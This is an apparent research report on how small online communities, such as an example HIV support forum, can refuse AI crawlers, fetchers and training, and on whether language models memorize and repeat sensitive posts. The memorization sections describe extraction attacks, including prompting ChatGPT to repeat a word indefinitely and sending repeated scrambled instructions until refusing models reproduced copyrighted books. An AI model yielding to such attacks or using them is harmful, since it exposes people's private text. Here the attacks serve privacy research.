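User-triggered fetchers obey robots.txt much less often. In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked chatbots to open their test pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant requested robots.txt first and stayed away when it disallowed them. Most of the others did not. The researchers also found 23 fetchers that outside developers used in the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store. One obeyed robots.txt, twenty never requested it, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly.

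Until December 9, 2025, OpenAI listed ChatGPT-User among the crawlers that site owners could manage through robots.txt. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed it from the list that day and added its warning that the rules may not apply. An operator who had blocked ChatGPT-User in 2024 could no longer rely on that rule.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested the major fetchers between September and November 2026. The researchers ran two websites, put an unguessable code on each page, and asked several AI companies' search tools questions that the tools could answer only by reading the page. Each question contained a marked address, so the researchers could tell which company had made a request even when the fetcher hid its name.

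Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, within a second before its first page, and it reused the rules for later pages. The test sites received no such request from OpenAI's or xAI's fetcher. The sites' files allowed every crawler to access every page, so no company broke a rule in this experiment, but a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow any restrictions in it.

The table lists each company's policy for its fetcher alongside the results of the 2024 test by Liu and colleagues and the 2026 test by Chen and colleagues.

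| Company | Policy on robots.txt | Test in November 2024 | Test in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules may not apply | Obeyed | Did not request the file |
| Anthropic | Respects it | Not tested | Requested the file within the hour before 99.9 percent of page requests |
| Meta | Made no promise to respect it | Obeyed, but under different names from the documented one | Not tested for this |
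| xAI | None stated | Not tested | Did not request the file |

Perplexity agrees with OpenAI and says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt. According to PPC Land, Google took the same position in March 2026, when it added Google-Agent to its official list of user-triggered fetchers.

xAI's fetcher is hard to refuse by any method that relies on recognizing it. Chen and colleagues found that it identified itself as an ordinary Mac browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. When they checked 100 of these requests by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, where one would expect to find a company's crawler. A small forum's operator who looked through her logs would most likely take the rest for people.

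### Is a fetcher more like a browser or a crawler?

OpenAI's argument that a user starts the visit is reasonable in the simplest case. Nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt before it opens a link. If someone pastes the address of a thread into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, ChatGPT does roughly what their browser would have done, so it seems odd that the forum could refuse ChatGPT but not the browser.

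But when someone asks where people discuss switching HIV pharmacies, the system selects which sites to open. That person did not request the forum and may not have known it existed, so this case is more serious for an obscure community.

Reusing fetched pages also weakens the comparison with a browser. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch for one user and answer other users' questions from the stored copies, whereas a browser shows a page only to the person who asked for it. The researchers add that robots.txt arguably applies to fetchers, because a program receives the page and the person who asked does not.

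Anthropic's practice shows that a company can run a fetcher and still check robots.txt. Anthropic's users lose some answers because the fetcher has to skip sites that refuse it. Some of them have good reasons to ask, such as someone newly diagnosed who wants to know whether a support group exists.

### How often fetchers reach refused pages

The company TollBit compared requests from AI page fetchers in the first half of 2026 with the robots.txt files of the sites they visited. On European sites, about 15 percent of the fetchers it could identify reached addresses that the sites had disallowed, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in the file. So did Bytespider and the search company You.com's Youbot, but ChatGPT-User did so on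 the most sites.

TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the company's policy. The figure for ChatGPT-User therefore reflects OpenAI's announced policy rather than a broken promise. PPC Land also notes that a fetcher that few sites disallow will have few bypasses however it behaves. Only 9 percent of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America, so a low count for a newer fetcher is weak evidence that it obeys robots.txt.

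TollBit sampled 3,906 publishers, 456 of them in Europe, rather than support groups, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit's business depends on publishers wanting to be paid for AI traffic. It found that AI bots ignored the typical European site's refusals nearly three times as often as a North American site's, but it is not clear why. Data from Cloudflare and from DataDome, a company that blocks bots, do not show the same regional gap in bot traffic generally, so the regional comparison is shaky. The finding about ChatGPT-User is better supported, because it matches OpenAI's own policy and Chen and colleagues' tests.

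In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (October 2026), OpenAI promised to honor a shared robots.txt signal that lets sites refuse AI training. The promise did not change OpenAI's policy on ChatGPT-User.

### Refusing at the server

Operators who don't trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can block them at the server, an approach usually called active blocking. The server recognizes a crawler by its name, network address or behavior, and responds with an error, a CAPTCHA or a decoy page. Active blocking is stronger than robots.txt because a crawler can't simply ignore it.

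Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They found that 1,433 sites treated the crawlers differently, and only 35 of those also refused them by name in robots.txt. Counting robots.txt files misses many sites that don't want AI crawlers. A developer who checks only robots.txt would not know about those refusals until the sites blocked their crawler.

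Blocking fails against programs that the server does not recognize, and many operators don't know which programs their tool recognizes. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's button for blocking AI bots, the company did not publish a list of what it blocked, so the researchers had to work it out by sending requests under hundreds of names. The button also couldn't stop Google from training on a page, because Google used the same crawler for search and training.

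Cloudflare has since tightened its rules. PPC Land reports that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on new customers' pages that carry ads. For customers who have chosen to block training, it now also blocks crawlers that combine training with search, including Google's. Cloudflare reasons that owners who run ads want human readers. The default would not cover a support forum without ads, so its operator would have to find the setting and turn it on.

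The usual argument against blocking crawlers, that it reduces traffic, carries less weight for an obscure community. PPC Land cites research by Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Newspapers depend on that traffic. The HIV forum has already asked search engines not to list it, so it would lose almost nothing by blocking Google's crawler, and it would no longer need Google to honor the noindex tag. Google might still list the forum's bare address, as it might with a robots.txt block. Blocking would hurt people who find such groups by asking a chatbot.

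### Copies that already exist

Changes to any of these controls affect only future visits, and only after a delay. OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a new robots.txt. Chen and colleagues changed pages after the fetchers had read them and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could keep answering from the old version for between 30 minutes and more than a day. The pages carried a standard instruction on how long a copy may be reused, but the companies largely ignored it. A chatbot may therefore still quote the forum member's post hours after she deletes it.

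Seiden and colleagues tested whether an owner could remove a site from chatbots' answers by disallowing crawlers in robots.txt or by taking the site offline. Neither worked well once a search engine or the chatbot's company had indexed the content. A support group that shuts down in alarm may therefore keep appearing in answers after its members have lost access to it.

Archives keep pages that were collected before their owners refused crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' test, so refusing it should stop new collection, and by late 2025 it was the crawler most often blocked by the top 1,000 websites. But most of the refusals are recent. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in April 2023 almost none of the text in the training datasets it discusses came from sites that restricted AI crawlers through robots.txt. A year later more than 5 percent did, and among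 the most actively maintained sites the share was over a quarter. Archives from before 2023 contain pages whose owners had little reason to refuse, because the crawlers they would now refuse either did not exist or had not yet attracted attention.

PPC Land reports that in November 2025 Common Crawl was supplying paywalled articles to AI companies over publishers' objections. A crawler without a subscription could have copied these articles if the paywalls sent the full text and hid it with a script. A forum whose login wall worked the same way would be just as exposed.

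CommonPool, a dataset for training models on images and text, shows how people who use an old collection can miss a site's refusal. Its makers took 12.8 billion image links and their captions from Common Crawl's archive and released them without the images, so each user downloads the images again from the original servers. By July 2025 people had downloaded the dataset over two million times.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined the English part of the smallest version of DataComp, an image-text dataset, and checked the robots.txt files of servers belonging to the 50 domains that supplied the most images. Of the 353,324 images on servers whose files mentioned Common Crawl's crawler, 313,920 (89 percent) were on servers that barred it entirely.

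Since Common Crawl respects robots.txt, Lee and colleagues suggest that the owners refused only after it had archived their pages. Another possible explanation is that some of the refusals never applied to the pages Common Crawl visited. Common Crawl collected the web pages on which the images appeared, whereas the researchers read the robots.txt files on the servers that store the images, which often belong to a different company. The figure shows that the dataset points to many images whose hosts now refuse the crawler, but not that Common Crawl ignored any refusals.

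The refusals do little to stop people from using the dataset today. By default, its download tool does not identify itself as an AI crawler, so a rule that names CCBot or GPTBot does not cover it. Of the images on servers with a rule for all crawlers, only 3.9 percent were on servers where that rule blocked the whole server. Terms of service also do little, since about 60 percent of the images from the 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

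Image owners still have one remedy, because deleting or moving a picture breaks the link to it. When Lee and colleagues tried the 12.8 million links in the smallest version, about 3 million no longer led to an image, whether or not the owner had removed it. Writers have no such remedy, because text collections such as the one taken from Archive of Our Own store the words themselves.

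## Can the newer opt-out signals say what an obscure community wants?

Robots.txt covers whether a crawler fetches a page, and noindex covers whether a search engine lists it, but neither covers what a company does with text it already has. Newer opt-out signals partly fill that gap with machine-readable requests not to use content for a given purpose, such as AI training.

The newer signals work best for refusing training. Operators can already refuse it in several ways, and in 2027 a single robots.txt entry should begin to cover Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signals do much less for the things an obscure community cares about most. A draft internet standard includes a way to refuse search, but the companies' recent commitments do not cover search refusals. Operators have no signal for asking companies not to connect a post to a person.

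### noai, TDMRep and Content Signals

The noai tag works much like noindex. An operator adds it to a page's code to refuse AI training on that page.

EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable way. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site's operator make that reservation in a file on the server, a tag on the page, or a header sent with the page. The protocol suits a newspaper better than a support forum, where most rightholders are members but only the operator controls the server.

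Few sites use TDMRep. In October 2026, a researcher at a Polish computing center checked 3.4 million sites in five countries for every kind of AI opt-out. TDMRep was the main method for at most 1.73 percent of the opt-outs in any of the five countries (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*).

Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, are more common. They add a line to robots.txt that names uses and gives an answer for each:

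```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A site with this line agrees to appear in search results but refuses AI training. That suits an online shop but not the HIV forum, which wants to stay out of both. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) uses similar categories. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards such as the one for robots.txt.

### The IETF's three categories

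The IETF's working group on AI preferences is writing a common vocabulary for these requests. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) sets out the September 2026 version, which has three categories. Keller and Thomson warn that this version does not yet reflect the group's consensus.

| Label | What it covers | What it leaves out | Example from the HIV forum |
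|---|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Training models that perform only non-generative tasks | A company trains a chatbot on the threads |
| ai-use | Giving a page to a generative model as input | Pages that the user provides directly | A chatbot finds the thread about missed pills and answers from it |
| search | Selecting pages and sending users to them, with links and short excerpts | Summaries | A search engine lists the thread |

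An operator allows a use with "y" and disallows it with "n". Any category she leaves out is "unknown". If the forum's operator writes `train-ai=n, search=n`, for example, she refuses training and search, and her preference on ai-use is unknown. The draft sets no default for unknown preferences, so each company decides how to treat the great majority of sites, which have stated no preference.

When several statements cover the same page, the most restrictive one applies. If the forum's robots.txt allowed training but one thread carried its own refusal, a company following the draft would leave that thread out of its training data. A contract, such as a license, can override this.

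A site that allows the search category also allows any processing the search application needs, including AI training, as long as the resulting models are used only for search. This permission overrides the other two categories, so a search company could still train a ranking model on the threads of a forum that sets `search=y, train-ai=n`.

The working group has not settled what counts as a page that the user provides directly. If pasting an address counts, ai-use=n would not cover a chatbot that summarizes a thread whose address the user pasted, though it would still cover a chatbot that picked the thread itself.

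Keller and Thomson write that preferences are "not a security mechanism". A company that receives a preference can choose whether to follow it, and Keller and Thomson do not say when it should.

A second draft covers how to attach these preferences to pages. Under Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, an operator can use a header or a new kind of line in robots.txt, both called Content-Usage. To refuse all three uses across the whole forum, she would write:

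```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=n
```

The "Allow" line matters even for a community that wants to be left alone, because under this draft, usage preferences apply only to pages that crawlers may fetch. If the operator replaced "Allow: /" with "Disallow: /", the preferences would no longer apply to any thread, on the assumption that nobody will have a copy.

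The preference that applies to a page is the one in robots.txt when the crawler fetches it. A later change applies only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again, so a line the operator adds in 2027 does not cover a copy from 2024. Preferences also tend to get lost when people copy text, because plain text has no standard place to record them. If someone pasted a thread into a dataset, the forum's opt-out would not be copied with it.

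### One entry for four companies

While the working group argued over the vocabulary, four large companies backed a simpler opt-out that covers only AI training. On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a short draft to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares the announcements.

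The draft uses an ordinary robots.txt group with an invented name in place of a crawler's. The forum's operator could write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /threads/
Allow: /threads/house-rules
```

No crawler goes by that name, which Kelley calls a policy token. Companies that support it will read the group as a preference that they not train on the threads but may train on the house rules. Google's software for reading robots.txt discards lines it does not recognize, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). A new name in the old format therefore has a practical advantage over a new kind of line, such as Content-Usage, which depends on every company updating its software.

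Sasson points out two limits that operators could easily miss. A group for all crawlers, which starts with an asterisk, never covers the token, so a site without a group for the token has expressed no training preference, however strict the rest of the file is. The token also does not keep crawlers out. A training crawler that respects it may still download every thread, and the company is then supposed to leave those threads out of training.

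None of the four companies had given a date earlier than February 2027 for honoring the token, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

| Company | When support starts | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training only. Grounding has its own setting |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of October 30 | Training. Existing rules for its crawlers stay in force |
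| Anthropic | Work has started, but no date | Training |

Google gives the token a wider scope by tying it to Google-Extended, its existing robots.txt setting. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's plan to treat a refusal under the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that setting. Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, and Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse only training. A newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles has reason to dislike this, but the wider scope helps the HIV forum, because one entry would keep its threads out of both Gemini's training and its grounded answers.

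The entry would not affect Google Search or its AI-written answers. The answers have a separate switch in Search Console, Google's service for site owners. Google launched it in test form after the UK's competition regulator required such a control, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. The switch has no effect on training, as PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains. The forum's noindex tags should already keep its threads out of both Search and the AI-written answers.

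Microsoft offers finer control. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) lists separate settings for training and grounding, plus a middle option that lets Microsoft's own products use a page but not the grounding services it sells to other companies. An operator can also set the training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides robots.txt. But Microsoft allows grounding by default, so an operator who adds only the shared token refuses training but leaves the threads available to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

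The commitments also leave gaps for people whose posts have already spread. Meta has not agreed to honor the token. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, called it "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, though he still thought it worth having (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition on publishing standards, objected that the draft treats training as permitted until a site refuses. Keller and Thomson's "unknown" is more neutral, though a company can treat that as permission too.

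Abu-Fadel also reports that robots.txt accounted for 0.15 percent of the roughly one billion requests that the four companies' crawlers made to a group of publishers in 30 days. Even a well-behaved crawler would request the file rarely, because one copy covers a whole site and the crawler may keep it for up to 24 hours.

### When an old tag changes its meaning

Operators who set a signal and forget about it can find that it no longer does what they intended. The noarchive tag, for example, originally asked search engines not to show a stored copy of a page through the "Cached" links that used to appear beside search results. This helped support forums, where a member who deleted a post would not want it to stay readable in a search engine's copy.

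In September 2023, Microsoft also began treating the noarchive tag as a request to keep a page out of its chatbot and out of AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining noarchive*). A related tag, nocache, limited both uses to the page's address, title and a short excerpt. Forums that had used noarchive for years thus gained an AI opt-out without doing anything. Google, by contrast, removed its cached links in 2024 and moved noarchive to a list of rules that it ignores.

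On March 1, 2027, Microsoft will stop treating either tag as a refusal of training or grounding. Pages without a new preference will allow grounding by default, so an operator who relied on the old tags and does nothing will be treated as permitting it. Sites that still use the old tags on December 15, 2026 can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, but it expires on September 30, 2027.

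An operator who switches over gradually could make things worse. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on every page. If the operator first tried a new preference on the house rules page, every thread would lose its old protection. Commercial publishers have search specialists to warn them of this, but the volunteer who runs a 300-member forum probably does not.

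### The example forum's options

The HIV forum currently uses only noindex. The table shows how the shared token would change its position once companies support it, assuming training crawlers obey robots.txt.

| Arrangement | Do training crawlers fetch the threads? | Training preference under the token | Can chatbots still answer from the threads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| noindex only | Yes | None | Yes, if their programs reach the page |
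| Wildcard rule refusing all crawlers | No | None | Yes, through fetchers that ignore robots.txt |
| Token only | Yes | Refused | Gemini Apps should not, but others can |
| Token plus rules refusing AI crawlers by name | No | Refused | Gemini Apps should not, but fetchers that ignore robots.txt can supply others |

The wildcard rule refuses all crawlers but does not state a preference about training. This matters because the text can still reach a developer through a third-party scraper, an older archive or a user's chatbot. A developer that then checked the forum's robots.txt for the token would not find it. It could reasonably infer that a site refusing all crawlers does not want to be training data, but the draft does not require that inference.

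The fourth arrangement makes the most sense for the forum. Unlike the wildcard rule, it lets search crawlers read the noindex tags, and it refuses training in both available ways:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Using both also avoids a conflict between the token and a rule for GPTBot, since OpenAI has not said which takes precedence. The operator would still need to refuse Microsoft's grounding separately, in the page template for the threads.

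### Who sets the signals

Lawenda's survey is the best evidence so far about whose wishes these signals express. He crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany over several months, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Of these, 45,837 had some kind of AI opt-out. The share ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

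Platforms and hosting companies set many of those opt-outs by default on behalf of their users, which Lawenda calls delegated consent. These defaults produced between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, one e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78 percent of opt-outs. Without its template, the national rate would have been 0.84 percent instead of 3.82 percent. Archived copies of 25 of its shops suggest that the company added the opt-out line in a single update in August or September 2026.

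Between 60 and 95 percent of sites refused AI training on platforms that do so by default, compared with at most 2.1 percent on platforms where the refusal was optional. On Squarespace, where owners have to turn it on, 0.19 percent did. Liu and colleagues had found that 17 percent of artists on Squarespace used the setting, which suggests that people with a strong interest in refusing do so more often, but that most of them still don't.

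For a support group, the choice of host may therefore matter more than anything else its operator does. A host for patient forums could refuse training for every group it serves, including those whose operators have never heard of robots.txt. But hosts choose defaults to suit their typical customer. Shoptet's default allows search, because shops want to be found. If a forum that uses noindex moved to a host with the same default, its robots.txt would contain "search=yes", which would contradict the noindex on its pages. A search engine that honors noindex would presumably still leave the threads out of its results.

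Recipients may also doubt that a default reflects what anyone wants. Keller and Thomson note that recipients can tell only that a preference in robots.txt came from the server, not whose preference it is. Lawenda compares this to Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal for refusing online tracking, whose effect depended on whether companies accepted it as the user's own choice. The legal weight of defaults under EU copyright law is unsettled. Permission raises the same doubt, since an operator who allows training may not have asked the members who wrote the posts.

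Lawenda's percentages are probably too low. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it rarely appear on a list built from its records. When he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official registry, 4.30 percent of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list. The list had missed about a third of the opt-outs. He also left out wildcard rules because they do not mention AI. Including them would have raised the range to between 1.19 and 4.03 percent. Network-level blocking does not show up in the files he collected.

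The survey covers all kinds of sites, many of them shops, and gives no separate figure for forums. In it, popular sites opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as less popular ones, depending on the country. Obscure communities are by definition among the less popular sites, so a developer who relied only on these signals would find refusals mostly on popular sites.

### Signals that members set themselves

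Members of a community may disagree with its operator or with each other, but most of the signals described so far give them no way to express their own preferences. An early exception was Usenet's "X-No-Archive: yes" line, which a person could add to a single message. The informal equivalent on Mastodon is #NOBOT, the profile tag that Damie and Cyffers honored when they mapped the network.

#NOBOT belongs to a person, not a site, so it expresses what that person wants in a way that a server's robots.txt cannot. It is also crude. It refuses every bot, with no way to distinguish a researcher counting accounts from a company collecting text for training. It works only if the person writing the bot knows the custom and checks profiles for it. One research team's courtesy is weak evidence that commercial crawlers do the same.

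Mastodon poses a further problem because its servers copy posts to one another. One server might refuse training in its robots.txt while another that holds copies of the same posts has no such rule. Illyes and Thomson's draft allows a partial fix, in which a server that receives content with a usage preference attached passes the preference on when it serves that content to others. Server software would need to support this, and operators would have to choose to use it.

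The member of the HIV forum has nothing like #NOBOT. The forum's software could let her mark her own threads with a Content-Usage header, and under the IETF's rule for conflicting statements her refusal would outweigh an operator's permission. But the header would cover the whole page, including other members' replies. That seems acceptable for a refusal. It would be troubling if one member could allow training on another's reply about her diagnosis, so the software would need to let members add only refusals.

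### Can a signal protect obscurity itself?

Communities like the HIV forum in effect want to say "do not make this easier to find". The search category comes closest. With `search=n`, the operator would refuse applications that select her pages and send people to them, and with `ai-use=n` she would refuse chatbots that find a thread and summarize it. Together these cover the two ways a stranger is most likely to find the forum by machine. But `search=n` adds little to noindex, which search engines already generally respect. Google has said it is moving ahead with the training category while discussions on the rest of the vocabulary continue.

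The definitions also have a gap. A use counts as search only if the results link back to the original page. Deja News, which let people search its own stored copies of Usenet messages, would probably not count if it showed the copies without a link. If it also used no generative AI, it would fall outside the other two categories. A community's operator could therefore refuse all three uses without refusing a tool like this, which damages obscurity as much as a search engine does.

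The operator also cannot make a preference depend on who is searching, although the vocabulary lets her set different preferences for the house rules and the threads. She may want a chatbot to mention the forum to someone newly diagnosed who is asking for support, but not to an employer asking about a particular teacher.

"Do not connect this to a person" is even harder to express, because no category covers re-identification. An ai-use refusal would apply to some attempts, including those by agents like the ones Lermen and colleagues built, if the agents retrieved the threads themselves. It would not apply if someone copied the member's posts and gave them to a model directly. The draft also excludes models used for classification, ranking or scoring from its definition of generative AI, so the definition would not cover a program that only scored how likely two accounts were to belong to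 the same person.

The working group could add a category for naming the person behind a pseudonym, since the draft allows extensions and its existing categories already describe outcomes rather than methods. Such a signal might restrain companies that want to be seen as responsible, but it would not stop a former partner with a grudge. It would also apply only to the forum, so if someone identified the teacher by comparing her posts with her school's staff page and an old public profile, it would not cover those two sites.

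## Can a model memorize and repeat a sensitive post?

Opt-out signals cannot undo past training on a post. Whether a model can later repeat the post depends largely on how many copies were in the training data. A model is unlikely to repeat a post word for word if it appeared only once, on one small forum. The risk is higher if other sites copied the post, if the model is large, or if the person asking already knows how the post begins. Most of the evidence comes from books, contact details and invented records, so applying it to a support forum requires some extrapolation.

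### Memorization and extraction

Memorization means that a model has stored particular training text. The model gives a memorized passage a much higher probability than comparable text it never saw. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage.

Researchers often test for extraction with a method from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). They give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest exactly. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) if the training data contains a *k*-token opening followed by the string, and the model outputs the string when it gets that opening and picks the most likely token at each step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number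 is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

A match can still be a coincidence, because a good model predicts a lot of ordinary text correctly. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Given the openings of Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from outside its training data about 24 percent as often as endings from inside it. If a chatbot wrote about someone missing her HIV pills when her pharmacy moved, that would be weak evidence that it had memorized her post. But if the same answer included the primary school, the ferry and the member's pseudonym, prediction alone would be a poor explanation.

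Their method also finds memorized text that nobody could extract in practice, because no one could prompt the model often enough to see it. For some books, a passage with a probability of little more than one in a billion billion billion was too likely for Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model, to have predicted it without memorizing it.

### Why a few copies can be enough

During training, a model predicts each token of a text, and the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. Suppose the forum member wrote that she takes the ferry to her clinic. If the model gave "ferry" a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9, and at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. General knowledge of English will not raise the probability to 0.5, since most people take a bus or a car. Storing something about this particular text would raise it that far, and training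 pushes the model slightly towards doing so every time the text comes up.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can memorize a few passages even if, on average, it predicts new text almost as well as its training text. Many people had assumed that memorization was negligible in large models because of that similar performance, and because developers trained the models on enormous datasets, often in a single pass.

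### The GPT-2 experiment

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The researchers generated 600,000 pieces of text, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of web text. They ranked these by six measures, most of which looked for text that GPT-2 predicted much more easily than expected, for example compared with a smaller model. They then picked 1,800 top-ranked samples, searched for them online, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help, confirming that GPT-2 had memorized 604 of them.

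Much of this was harmless, such as news headlines and software licenses. But 53 items came from forums or wikis, 15 contained pseudonyms, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 produced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document. It also reproduced some text that had since disappeared from the web. Sometimes it combined unrelated fragments. In an article about a real murder from 2013, it named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer.

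The finding is less alarming for a single post than "only one document" suggests, because a document can repeat a string and GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times. The researchers found a page that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the three listed links that appeared 17 times or fewer. Over 12 passes, the model processed a link that appeared 33 times about 400 times.

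### Copies, model size and prompt length

The 2022 experiments measured what makes extraction easier. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They prompted the models with text from the training data and counted an extraction when a model produced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. Three things mattered:

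| Factor | What they found |
|---|---|
| Copies in the training data | Models rarely repeated text that appeared only a few times, and did so far more often as the copies ran into the hundreds |
| Model size | A model ten times larger reproduced an additional 19 percent of the test passages |
| Length of the prompt | The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens of the original and 65 percent after 450 |

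The researchers deliberately chose many passages with a large number of copies, so the percentages are not the odds for a typical web page. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data as a whole. They also showed that larger models were not just better at guessing. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for GPT-Neo.

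The effect of prompt length is less worrying for a forum than it looks, because a person who can type in the first 450 tokens of the post about missed pills probably has the whole post already. Someone who saw only part of it, perhaps in a screenshot, and wants the rest is a greater risk.

### Extraction from ChatGPT

In 2023, the problem seemed largely solved in ChatGPT, because its developers had trained it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing whatever text it received. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02 percent of its output matched long stretches of known web text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got around this training by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes drifted into other text, some of it copied directly from its training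 data.

They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web data. They also tested outputs for personal information, and 16.9 percent contained memorized details such as phone numbers, addresses, names with birthdays and, in one case, a person's email signature.

The attack worked on one model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. An attacker could not choose what came out, so the attack was a poor way to look up a particular forum member. It is more useful as evidence that a chatbot can have memorized text without appearing to. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of passages they had already extracted, it completed only 3.5 percent of them, so the standard test would have missed nearly all of this text.

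### Production models since 2025

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent them many scrambled versions of the instruction until they complied. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book each model produced nearly word for word in its best run.

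| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8 percent |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0 percent |

These models are more than a year old, so the results don't show how newer ones would behave, but they show that companies' safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction. However, Harry Potter is among the most copied and quoted books, and the researchers chose mostly books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

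Contact details are closer to what a forum might contain. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, an older family of open models. Given the text that came before each one, the version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6 percent exactly, and the smallest version reproduced 2.7 percent. These are short strings with a single correct answer, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a paragraph describing someone's week.

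### Finding out whether a post was used

A forum member might want to know whether a company trained on her post. Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. In its strongest form, researchers train many comparison models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to measure how well a test can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored between about 0.55 and 0.7 under typical training conditions. It did better when a model was trained on each text more than once. In one comparison, a second pass over the data raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.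 They found no correlation between how easily the test recognized a text and whether the model would reproduce it, so a negative result on one does not rule out the other.

A member who wants proof could not afford to train even one comparison model, and with these scores the answer would be unreliable even if she could. An outsider would have the same difficulty, which gives members some protection. In any case, outsiders need the text of the post to run the test, and by the time they have it, the harm has probably happened.

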